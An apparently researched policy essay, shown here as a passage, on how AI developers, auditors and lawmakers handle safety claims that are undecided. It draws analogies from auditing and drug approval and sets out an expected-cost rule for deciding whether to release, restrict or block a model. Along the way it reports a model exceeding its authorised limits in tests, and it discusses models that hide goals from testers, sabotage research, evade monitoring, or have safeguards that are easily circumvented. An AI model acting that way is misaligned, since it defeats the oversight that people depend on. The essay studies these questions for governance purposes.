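The argument for the safeguards depended on a fourth claim, that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason secretly or carry out complex long-term plans, so monitoring would make ambitious sabotage very difficult. For a developer that cannot verify claim D, this argument may be the best available substitute, because it does not require the model to have good goals. However, it does require the model to lack certain abilities, and claims of that kind tend to become undecided as models improve. The developer could then have no verified claim about either the model's goals or the safeguards.

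In Version 3.4, Anthropic warns that once research is highly automated, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and it says developers should consider whether the systems have manipulated that evidence. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence but does not specify what would meet them.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI's tests had found a fault. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was authorised to do, which refuted the claim that it stays within them. Restricting who could use the model would not have fixed this, since it could exceed its limits even when working for someone with harmless intentions. The remedy is to change the model or enforce the limits from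 outside it, and then test again.

OpenAI also proposed in September 2026 to require safety cases before training continues. Under this proposal, a safety case that left an important claim undecided could stop training, before any decision about release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a narrower rule, which required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

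An earlier gate makes sense for models that might be dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI feared with Astra. But the evidence is weaker at that point, because the developer has to make claims about abilities and goals that the model may acquire only later in training. The developer could reduce this problem by dividing training into short stages and testing the model after each one. The safety case would then have to cover only the next stage, and the developer could decide in advance which results would make it stop training.

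## What auditors and the law do with claims that cannot be verified

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own rules for dangers they could not rule out, and they largely judge their own compliance. Financial auditors also deal with claims that nobody has proved or disproved, and they have detailed rules about what to tell readers. Lawmakers have concentrated on what companies may say and must publish, and have paid less attention to checks that end without a conclusion.

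### Adverse opinions and disclaimers

A company's financial statements are a set of claims about its money, and an auditor reports whether they give a fair picture. A clean opinion requires enough evidence that the statements as a whole contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect readers' decisions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for auditors in many countries, sets the rules for all other cases in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*.

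The type of opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, affect items that could make up a substantial part of the statements, or concern a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the statements.

| What went wrong | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
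|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the effects" of the problem | Adverse opinion: the statements are not fair |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects" of the problem | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor gives no opinion |

Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept the same definition of "pervasive" and the same three modified opinions in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

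An adverse opinion corresponds to a refuted claim, and a disclaimer corresponds to an undecided one. An auditor can give an adverse opinion without knowing the size of the error. In one of the standard's examples, a company leaves a newly acquired subsidiary out of its group accounts. Nobody has worked out the effect on the figures, but the omission breaks the accounting rules and including the subsidiary would have changed many items, so the opinion is adverse. Similarly, testers who obtained serious help with a biological weapon from the chat model would refute claim C without measuring how often the model gives such help.

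The rules for a disclaimer are meant to stop readers from relying on the statements. The auditor must explain why the evidence was missing, and may say only that the company engaged it to audit the statements, not that it audited them. The report must also omit the usual section on key audit matters, because describing the auditor's other work could make the statements look more credible than they are. Even in a qualified opinion, the auditor should not use the phrase "subject to", which the IAASB considers not clear or forceful enough.

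The heading "Qualified Opinion" has a similar weakness, since it covers both a known error and missing evidence. Readers have to notice the word "possible", or read the auditor's reasons, to tell which applies.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the statements as a whole generally may not approve individual items in the same report. A ledger that marked some claims about an AI system as verified and others as undecided would break this rule. The rule suits investors who want one judgement on a company's accounts, but it would suit AI developers less well, because their engineers need to know which claims still need work. The reason for the rule still applies to AI, because a developer that advertised only its verified claims could make the model look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

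The standard also covers an extremely rare case in which the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot form an opinion because the uncertainties might interact. Kleene's "and" does not allow for this case, since the whole counts as verified whenever every part is verified. The case may be more common in AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can make an unsafe system, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of software that chains many of its actions together. A release gate can account for such interactions by requiring a separate claim about the whole system.

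Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to an auditor's disclaimer, but no outside rule governed what Anthropic had to do next.

### When a company refuses access

Sometimes the evidence exists but managers will not let the auditor see it, for example by stopping the auditor from watching a warehouse stock count. The auditor must then ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the managers and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

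A company's refusal to provide evidence may lead an auditor to suspect fraud, but it does not by itself produce an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In law, an adverse inference usually means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but when a company withholds evidence, that standard provides only for a qualified opinion, withdrawal or a disclaimer of opinion.

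A good argument for the stricter rule is that a developer that expects a test to refute claim C would prefer an undecided verdict, and could get one by keeping the testers out. But a developer may have legitimate reasons to refuse access, such as protecting trade secrets or information about pathogens, so the proposal includes arbitration for disputes. An auditor could also record C as undecided and name the refusal as the cause. The record would then be accurate, but the developer would still have an incentive to refuse if the release gate gave the claim a soft pass.

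### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough an audit was. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Problems it could detect | Problems it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks, mostly using the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
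| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to the model's internals | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
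| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes the auditor's confidence and does not grade the company. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

A claim can be undecided at one level and verified at the next. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for claim A, that the released model is the one the testers examined, while an AAL-2 auditor would check it. For abilities like the one in claim C, the sample AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would also be true if the model had the ability but the auditors had failed to draw it out.

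The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Neither would settle claim D. Much of the extra work at the top two levels is meant to catch a company that deceives its auditors, which is a different problem from a model that deceives its developer. AAL-3 would include extensive research into the model's internals, but alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses.

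Under the proposal, an audit report would state the assurance level, the conclusions, any reservations, and what the auditors excluded and why, including any denial of access. This list has no equivalent of a disclaimer, so auditors who could not reach a conclusion would have to explain this in their own words. A standard label would help, because a developer could otherwise announce that an audit was complete without mentioning that it was inconclusive. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and could gain influence if companies adopted it.

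### Laws about what a company says

US advertising law puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, such as laboratory tests, the company must have that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence it needs depends on factors such as the cost of getting it and the consequences if the claim is false. An unsupported claim can therefore be unlawful even if it later proves true.

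The Commission applied this rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado agreed to an order that forbids it from making claims about the effectiveness of such tools unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them.

The test results contradicted Workado's claim, which put the company in a weaker position than an undecided claim would have. But the order also covers undecided claims, because it requires Workado to have evidence before it makes a claim. It restricts only what Workado says, so the company can still sell the detector without the 98% figure. If the same rule applied to the chat model, the developer could release the model while C was undecided but could not advertise that it is unable to help with biological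 weapons.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The two laws differ most over a claim that is true but unsupported. Suppose a developer announces that its model has no hidden goals. The claim is true, but the developer has hardly looked for any. In an advertisement, the claim would lack a reasonable basis. Under SB 53 it would not be false, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it misled people, perhaps by implying that the developer had evidence. If the developer had tested the model carefully but was wrong, SB 53's exception might protect it.

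Both laws give a developer a reason to describe undecided claims honestly, but don't require it to settle them. A developer that writes "we could not determine whether the model has hidden goals" has made a true statement with an adequate basis. Under the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, however, a signatory that could not determine whether the risks were acceptable would have to take further measures before going ahead.

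### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the act, SB 315, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment must not depend on the results. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

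The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements for the framework, not whether the model is safe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* mentions risks from a model that gets around oversight. A developer has to describe how it manages catastrophic risks of this kind, but does not have to prove that its model would never get around oversight. If the developer's framework says it will test for hidden goals and publish the results, an auditor could verify compliance while claim D stayed undecided.

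How demanding an audit is therefore depends on the developer's framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, which would give an auditor a strict rule to check. A policy that only required the company to discuss whether a model is dangerous would be much easier to follow. Strict promises also carry more legal risk, because Illinois can fine developers that violate their own frameworks up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

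According to Morrison Foerster, the audit report must cover substantial compliance or material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The firm describes no procedure for an auditor who cannot tell whether the developer complied. Illinois could fill this gap by requiring the auditor to state which parts of the framework it could not check, and requiring the state agency that receives the report to follow up on those parts.

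The White House accord, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much looser. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The article mentions no commitment about what happens if the auditor reaches no conclusion. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that released a model after an inconclusive audit would face no legal penalty under the accord.

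### What outside evaluators can do in practice

Financial auditors usually have months to work and a standard to cite when managers obstruct them, but evaluators of AI models often have neither. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. In its disclosure, which NPR quotes, SecureBio wrote that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, an industry standard for evaluators.

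Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the bargaining power of the companies, which decide who gets access. He called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois audits would only partly meet this demand, because they start in 2028 and concern compliance.

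Short deadlines matter because an undecided verdict on claim C may be due more to a lack of testing time than to the model. A developer that allows four days for a test and then reports that outside experts found nothing alarming has given readers little evidence. Because SecureBio disclosed the time limit, readers can at least take it into account.

Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. METR's undecided measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol went through an approval process at OpenAI, and METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. In September, Anthropic arranged for staff of the consulting firm Accenture to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. The firms did not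 address this relationship as a potential conflict of interest in their press releases.

Most published evaluations involve no outsiders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### How companies respond to findings

An evaluation can affect safety only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, examined 1,120 findings in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

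For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the risks, because a developer might fix a problem quietly or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluators who prompted it. The Belfer Center therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a developer fixed a problem quietly or did not fix it at all.

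The study covers evidence of danger, so it does not measure what companies do after an inconclusive evaluation. Companies seem unlikely to respond more often when evaluators have found nothing definite. The authors recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, checking repairs and following up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. These could also cover undecided claims if they required a company to say what evidence was missing and whether it planned to get it.

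### The audit gap

Better access and longer deadlines would settle some claims, but might not settle those about hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that recent laws and policies presuppose evidence that evaluators cannot supply. Their term "audit gap" refers to the difference between the access this evidence would require and the access independent evaluators normally get. They judge that better access could close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, but that current tools cannot close the gap for SB 53.

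Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that tests can show that a model has an ability, and can measure its bias or robustness, but cannot establish claim D, because a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. People often treat such claims, which may still be true, as better supported than they are. Seth and Sankarapu call this "fragile assurance".

They are less convincing about claims like C. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing narrow limits on ability when the consequences are moderate, but not for catastrophic abilities. Severe consequences justify demanding more evidence, but they do not change what a test can show. If a skilled testing campaign reliably draws out an ability from models known to have it, its failure on a new model is evidence that the new model lacks that ability, even a catastrophic one.

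The legal part of the argument also depends on interpretation. SB 53 requires disclosure and forbids misleading statements, but it does not require proof that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer may satisfy a law by documenting its own work, and say they are measuring whether outsiders could check the underlying claim. They compared only four of their 21 laws and policies with the original texts, though these included SB 53 and the EU rules. Their ratings also partly reflect their own judgement of what access evaluators should have.

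They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in practice. If 10 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would flag nearly all of them, along with about 100 honest ones. The researchers also tested the probes on scenarios in which they knew which answers were deceptive, and a hidden goal that arose by accident might look different.

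Seth and Sankarapu therefore want to combine probes with two other kinds of evidence. Evaluators would disable parts of the network to see whether the behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after its safety training. Independent bodies would set the minimum standards in advance, and the verifier would publish its verdict even if it reproduced the developer's evidence only in part or not at all.

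The proposed trial covers only claims that someone can check on a set of test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Such claims are closer to claim B than to claim D, so the trial would begin with the claims that ordinary tests already handle best. It could show whether outsiders can reproduce evidence from inside a model, which they would need to do before using such evidence to check harder claims.

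If the method fails, Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Some narrower claims may already be verifiable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. That evidence covers one kind of hidden goal in models that researchers have already studied. An auditor might be able to verify a claim of that scope while leaving claim D undecided.

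## Should an undecided claim block release?

Even with better audits, the chat model could reach its release date with claims C and D undecided, and somebody would have to decide whether to block it, restrict it or give it a soft pass. The arguments on each side depend heavily on how likely the danger is and how much harm it would do. An expected-loss calculation can show how much these two factors change the answer.

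### Who should carry the burden of proof

An undecided claim blocks release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if outside testers have to find a danger first. The argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it controls the model, the records and most of the expertise, while outside evaluators may get only a few days to test it. US drug companies already carry this burden, because the Food and Drug Administration requires them to run trials before they can sell a new drug.

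The standard of proof also affects which products companies put forward. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a company with a drug that does not work. A trial costs C, approval would bring in revenue R, and the drug has a chance τ of passing by luck. The trial is worth running if τR is greater than C, so a regulator that sets τ above C/R will attract useless drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a late-stage trial at about $200 million. For a drug that would earn $10 billion, C/R is 2%, so a useless drug with a 5% chance of passing by luck would be worth a trial.

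AI safety tests can cost very little relative to the money at stake. If a test costs $1 million and the release is worth $1 billion, the test costs only 0.1% of the release's value. If the test had a 5% chance of a false pass, a developer that expected its model to fail would still gain on average by taking it. To discourage this, the test would need a very low false-pass rate or a substantial penalty for failing.

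A common objection to the drug comparison is that the FDA has often been too cautious, keeping safe and effective drugs from patients. Critics note that the UK authorised a Covid vaccine before the US did. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports a similar complaint that holding Bayesian trials to conventional limits on false approvals makes the thresholds too conservative, so more good drugs fail. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance allows exceptions that the company and the agency agree on.

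The FDA has also faced heavy criticism for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily, so not all of its critics want looser rules. Aviation regulators hear fewer complaints about excessive caution, probably because caution in aviation mostly raises costs, whereas a patient who cannot get a drug may die. Most uses of a chat model are closer to the aviation case, though some medical uses are not. The objection mainly concerns how much evidence to require. A regulator can place the burden of proof on developers and still accept moderate evidence when the possible harm is moderate.

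Another objection is that nobody knows what would count as proof, so the rule would amount to a ban. This is a serious problem for claim D. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that its authors know of no safety case arguing that a model, because it is aligned, cannot cause harm in any setting. More generally, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that few developers had adopted safety cases and that experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

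Requiring developers to provide evidence would be more workable than requiring proof. A developer would have to show what it tested, how likely the tests were to find the danger, and how it would handle the remaining uncertainty. It could do this for claim D, although the claim would stay undecided.

### Errors that cannot be undone

A developer that blocks a safe model can release it later, losing mostly the benefit users would have had in the meantime, whereas it may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights or a pathogen that somebody has made with the model's help. This difference favours waiting, especially if a short delay would produce much better evidence.

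However, if no available test can settle a claim, waiting for a verdict could keep a useful model from users indefinitely.

Blocking a release also leaves some of the danger in place. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could misuse the model, and a misaligned model could sabotage research while the company used it internally. Blocking release prevents misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops the risks from that use, but the weights could still be stolen for as long as they exist.

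METR therefore recommends testing models earlier, forecasting their abilities before training, securing the weights, monitoring internal use and telling the public more. It still considers testing before release necessary. Its argument supports adding gates before training and before wide internal use, but gives little support to a soft pass at release, because release exposes the model to many more people who might misuse it.

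### Why a soft pass discourages testing

Suppose a gate blocks a model if claim C is refuted but lets it through if C is undecided. A developer that has not tested for C can already release its model, so a bad test result would block the release and a good one would change nothing. Under a fail-closed gate, which also blocks the model if C is undecided, an untested model cannot pass, so testing can only improve the developer's chance of release.

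People sometimes avoid inconvenient information even without such a rule. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants decided how to share money with someone else. Some participants used uncertainty about the consequences for the other person as an excuse for a selfish choice.

Sceptical buyers can sometimes get sellers to disclose information that no law requires them to disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak. The same reasoning continues down to an empty box, so buyers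 should assume the worst consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Economists call this "unravelling", and Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year.

If this reasoning worked at a release gate, developers with good results would publish them, and reviewers could assume the worst about everyone else. But the reasoning requires reviewers to know that the developer has the information. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a 1985 model by Ronald Dye dropped this assumption. If some honest sellers have no evidence and cannot prove it, a seller with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

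Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous ability, tests for it are always right, and developers publish only good results. Then every developer of a dangerous model publishes nothing, while developers of safe models do so only if they have not tested.

| Developers that have run the test | Chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| None | 10% |

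A developer's silence is therefore strong evidence of danger only if nearly every developer has run the test. Reviewers have good reason to be suspicious of a developer that reports nothing on claim C, where developers can run known tests, but they can infer little from a missing result on claim D, where no adequate test exists. A public register that lists tests before they begin would help reviewers see which developers had evidence to disclose. *Bounded Loops* closes a similar loophole by not counting an agent's own empty file as "could not decide".

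Requiring developers to publish every result can backfire if they are free not to test. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary but do not test when it is mandatory. Under a mandatory rule, buyers know that a silent seller has no results, so they offer the price of an average product. Testing could raise or lower that price, so on average the seller gains nothing by it. A law that requires developers to publish test results should therefore also require them to run the tests.

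Larger penalties may not help either. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later model by Dye in which higher damages for silence reduce disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation become less wary of silent sellers. These are theoretical results about rational buyers and sellers. A release gate can avoid much of the problem by blocking any untested AI model.

A fail-closed gate gives developers an incentive to find that their models are safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, described this problem in a February 2026 post written in a personal capacity. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

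This is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer give the verdict. It is also a reason to offer restricted release, since a developer will find it easier to admit uncertainty if doing so does not block release altogether.

Karnofsky's post also contains some evidence for strict rules. He believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving dangerous help. A commenter replied that about ten hours of effort would still get around the safeguards on almost any model, a minor obstacle for someone serious about building a weapon. Neither gave data, and the commenter admitted to having spent only about five hours on the question.

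A soft pass can also be unintentional. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that passed a system for two weeks on checks that had never run.

### What blocking costs

Testing cannot prove that something never happens, so a release gate that required such proof would block every model. Even a claim that the rate of harm is low may need more tests than anyone can run if the harm is very rare and severe.

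False blocks also deprive people of useful systems. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) measured the trade-off for software that generates answers, checks them, and decides when to release one. A simple rule released an answer on 99.3% of the tasks the software could solve and on 6.7% of those it could not. A rule with a stricter error limit released no answers on the unsolvable tasks, but it released answers on only 77% of the solvable ones.

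If half of all tasks were unsolvable, the cautious rule would be better only if a false release did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false block. But the test was probably small. The published rates of false release are consistent with a test set of 30 unsolvable tasks. With a set that size, the cautious rule's true rate could be as high as about 9.5%.

Blocking a model that is good at finding security flaws also keeps it from people who would use it to fix them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between defenders and attackers. In its case study of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, giving the model to defenders first was the best strategy at every cost examined. The benefit depended on the new model's lead over the previous one, not on its absolute ability. The inputs are a panel's estimates, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for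 how long it should last.

Blocking may also achieve little if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said that some competitors would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because it would improve their chances of winning and help them recruit.

This argument depends on two further claims, that the rival will release its model and that the model is just as dangerous. The developer can rarely verify either, and it has an interest in believing both. Even if both are true, restricted release may be better than a soft pass, because it avoids giving attackers another model to try.

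### Learning from use

People discover some dangers only after a system is in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that nobody can list all of an AI system's hazards in advance, because new abilities and risks appear only in deployment-like conditions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses harms that build up over repeated use of a system, such as a companion chatbot, when no single answer is clearly at fault. A test that scores answers one at a time would miss these harms.

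The paper does not require developers to rule out every long-term harm before release. It recommends more evidence for products sold as companions or personal advisers than for those with more limited roles, and says developers can test reversible safeguards while they gather it. This approach is sensible for harms that develop slowly and that someone is monitoring for, but observing a system in use is a bad way to learn about a danger whose first visible sign could be a catastrophe. Developers can also learn from use without releasing the system to everyone, because a small group of monitored users can reveal many of the same problems.

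Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies similar reasoning to the rules themselves. Other industries took decades to develop rigorous risk management. Some people want to delay AI until its risk management is mature, and others want to delay regulation until then. He finds both options less appealing given how long the wait could be. He would rather have companies adopt rough rules early, notice what goes wrong, and revise them.

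The rules he had in mind were if-then commitments, such as the one in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They tie safeguards to a named ability, as the capability thresholds in developers' policies do. As worded, such a commitment applies only to models that have the ability, so it doesn't cover a model that might have it.

Governments find it harder to revise their rules, because each change to a law requires another political fight and an agency's powers are difficult to take back. Karnofsky therefore suggested laws that require companies to publish their practices and undergo outside audits but leave the details to the companies. He also suggested institutes that can advise but not enforce, and broad guidance for courts on AI harms. When he wrote this, he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic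 and OpenAI.

By 2026, he thought the early rules contained a mistake. He and others had imagined that models would cross a single line, and that the danger would then be clear enough to justify a pause. Instead, Anthropic's verdicts on biological risk stayed undecided. He concluded that companies should set ambitious but achievable safety goals and should not commit in advance to pausing on their own.

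The weakness of revisable rules is that a company can change them when they become inconvenient. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and considered the change a broken promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was binding. A developer could keep the benefits of revision by being allowed to change a rule for future models but not for one already being considered for release.

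### An expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that the safety claim is false, L the loss from a false release and B the loss from a false block. Releasing the system has an expected cost of pL, because it does harm only if the claim is false. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it wastes something only if the claim is true. Release is therefore better than blocking only if

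pL < (1 − p)B, or p < B/(B + L).

If a false release and a false block are equally bad, blocking has the lower expected loss when the probability that the system is unsafe is above 50%. If a false release is 1,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. Evidence that a system is "probably safe" can therefore justify release when the stakes are low, but it is far too weak when they are high.

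The formula is standard in decision theory. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. The paper repeats its calculation for seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, which is useful when people disagree about the right ratio.

Kaur uses the same rule to calculate how many tests a regulator should require. Suppose the regulator considers a false release 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be elevated or at an acceptable level half as high. Justifying release then takes 915 independent tests with no harmful answers if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

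As an example with all the options, suppose B is 1, L is 1,000, and claim C has a 0.5% chance of being false. Restricting the release reduces the benefit by 0.3, counting the extra work, and leaves 5% of the expected loss from a full release. The developer could also run a further test, which reduces the benefit by 0.1, counting the delay, and settles the claim 30% of the time.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
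|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.005 × 1,000 | 5 |
| Block | 0.995 × 1 | About 1 |
| Restricted release | 0.3 + 0.05 × 5 | 0.55 |
| Further test, then restricted release if C is still undecided | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.55 | About 0.49 |

Blocking is much better than a soft pass, but restricted release leads to about half the loss of blocking. The further test is worth running because it has a 30% chance of removing the remaining loss of 0.55. This reduces the loss by 0.165 on average, while running the test adds 0.1. This assumes the test never gives a wrong verdict and is as likely to settle a true claim as a false one.

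A test that can only refute the claim is worth less. Suppose it finds the dangerous ability 30% of the time when the model has it. If the test finds nothing, p falls only from 0.5% to about 0.35%, and the developer still has to restrict the release. With the test, the total expected cost is about 0.57, slightly more than the cost of restricting the release without testing. The developer should pay no more than about 0.075 for such a test.

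The next table shows the option with the lowest expected loss for other values of p and L, leaving out the further test. B is still 1, and restricted release still adds a loss of 0.3 and leaves 5% of L.

| Chance that the claim is false | L = 10 | L = 1,000 | L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release | Release | Restrict |
| 0.5% | Release | Restrict | Block |
| 5% | Restrict | Block | Block |

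When L is 1,000, restricted release has the lowest expected loss if p is between about 0.03% and 1.4%. Below that range, the drawbacks of the restrictions outweigh the danger they prevent, and above it, the 5% of the loss that remains under restrictions is too great to justify release.

The answer also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the developer bears all of the loss from a false block but only 1% of the loss from a false release, because most victims would be other people. Its own L is then 10, and its threshold for preferring release to a block rises from about 0.1% to about 9%. It could follow the formula honestly and still release models that are much too dangerous for everyone else. The developer should therefore not be the only one to choose L.

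The argument about rivals fits into the same formula. If 90% of the loss would happen anyway because of a rival's release, the developer's decision affects only the other 10%, so L falls from 1,000 to 100. With p at 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.5 for release, about 1 for blocking and about 0.33 for restricted release. The rival's release makes blocking less attractive, but restricted release is still the best of the three.

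METR points out that a model can be dangerous before release. If thieves could steal the weights regardless of the release decision, that risk is the same for all three options and doesn't change how they rank. It matters more for the earlier decision whether to train the model, and for how well the developer protects it afterwards.

### When the probability is unknown

Nobody can calculate p for claims C or D from past frequencies, so any number will be partly a judgement. If people can say how likely they think each value is, only the weighted average matters in the formula. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, so with L at 1,000 they should block the release, even though restricted release would be best if p were 0.1%.

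Sometimes people cannot give even these probabilities. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would reduce, from ambiguity, which would remain no matter how much data there was. Claim B mostly involves uncertainty, if the prompts are representative. Claim D involves ambiguity, because more tests of the same kind can't show how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

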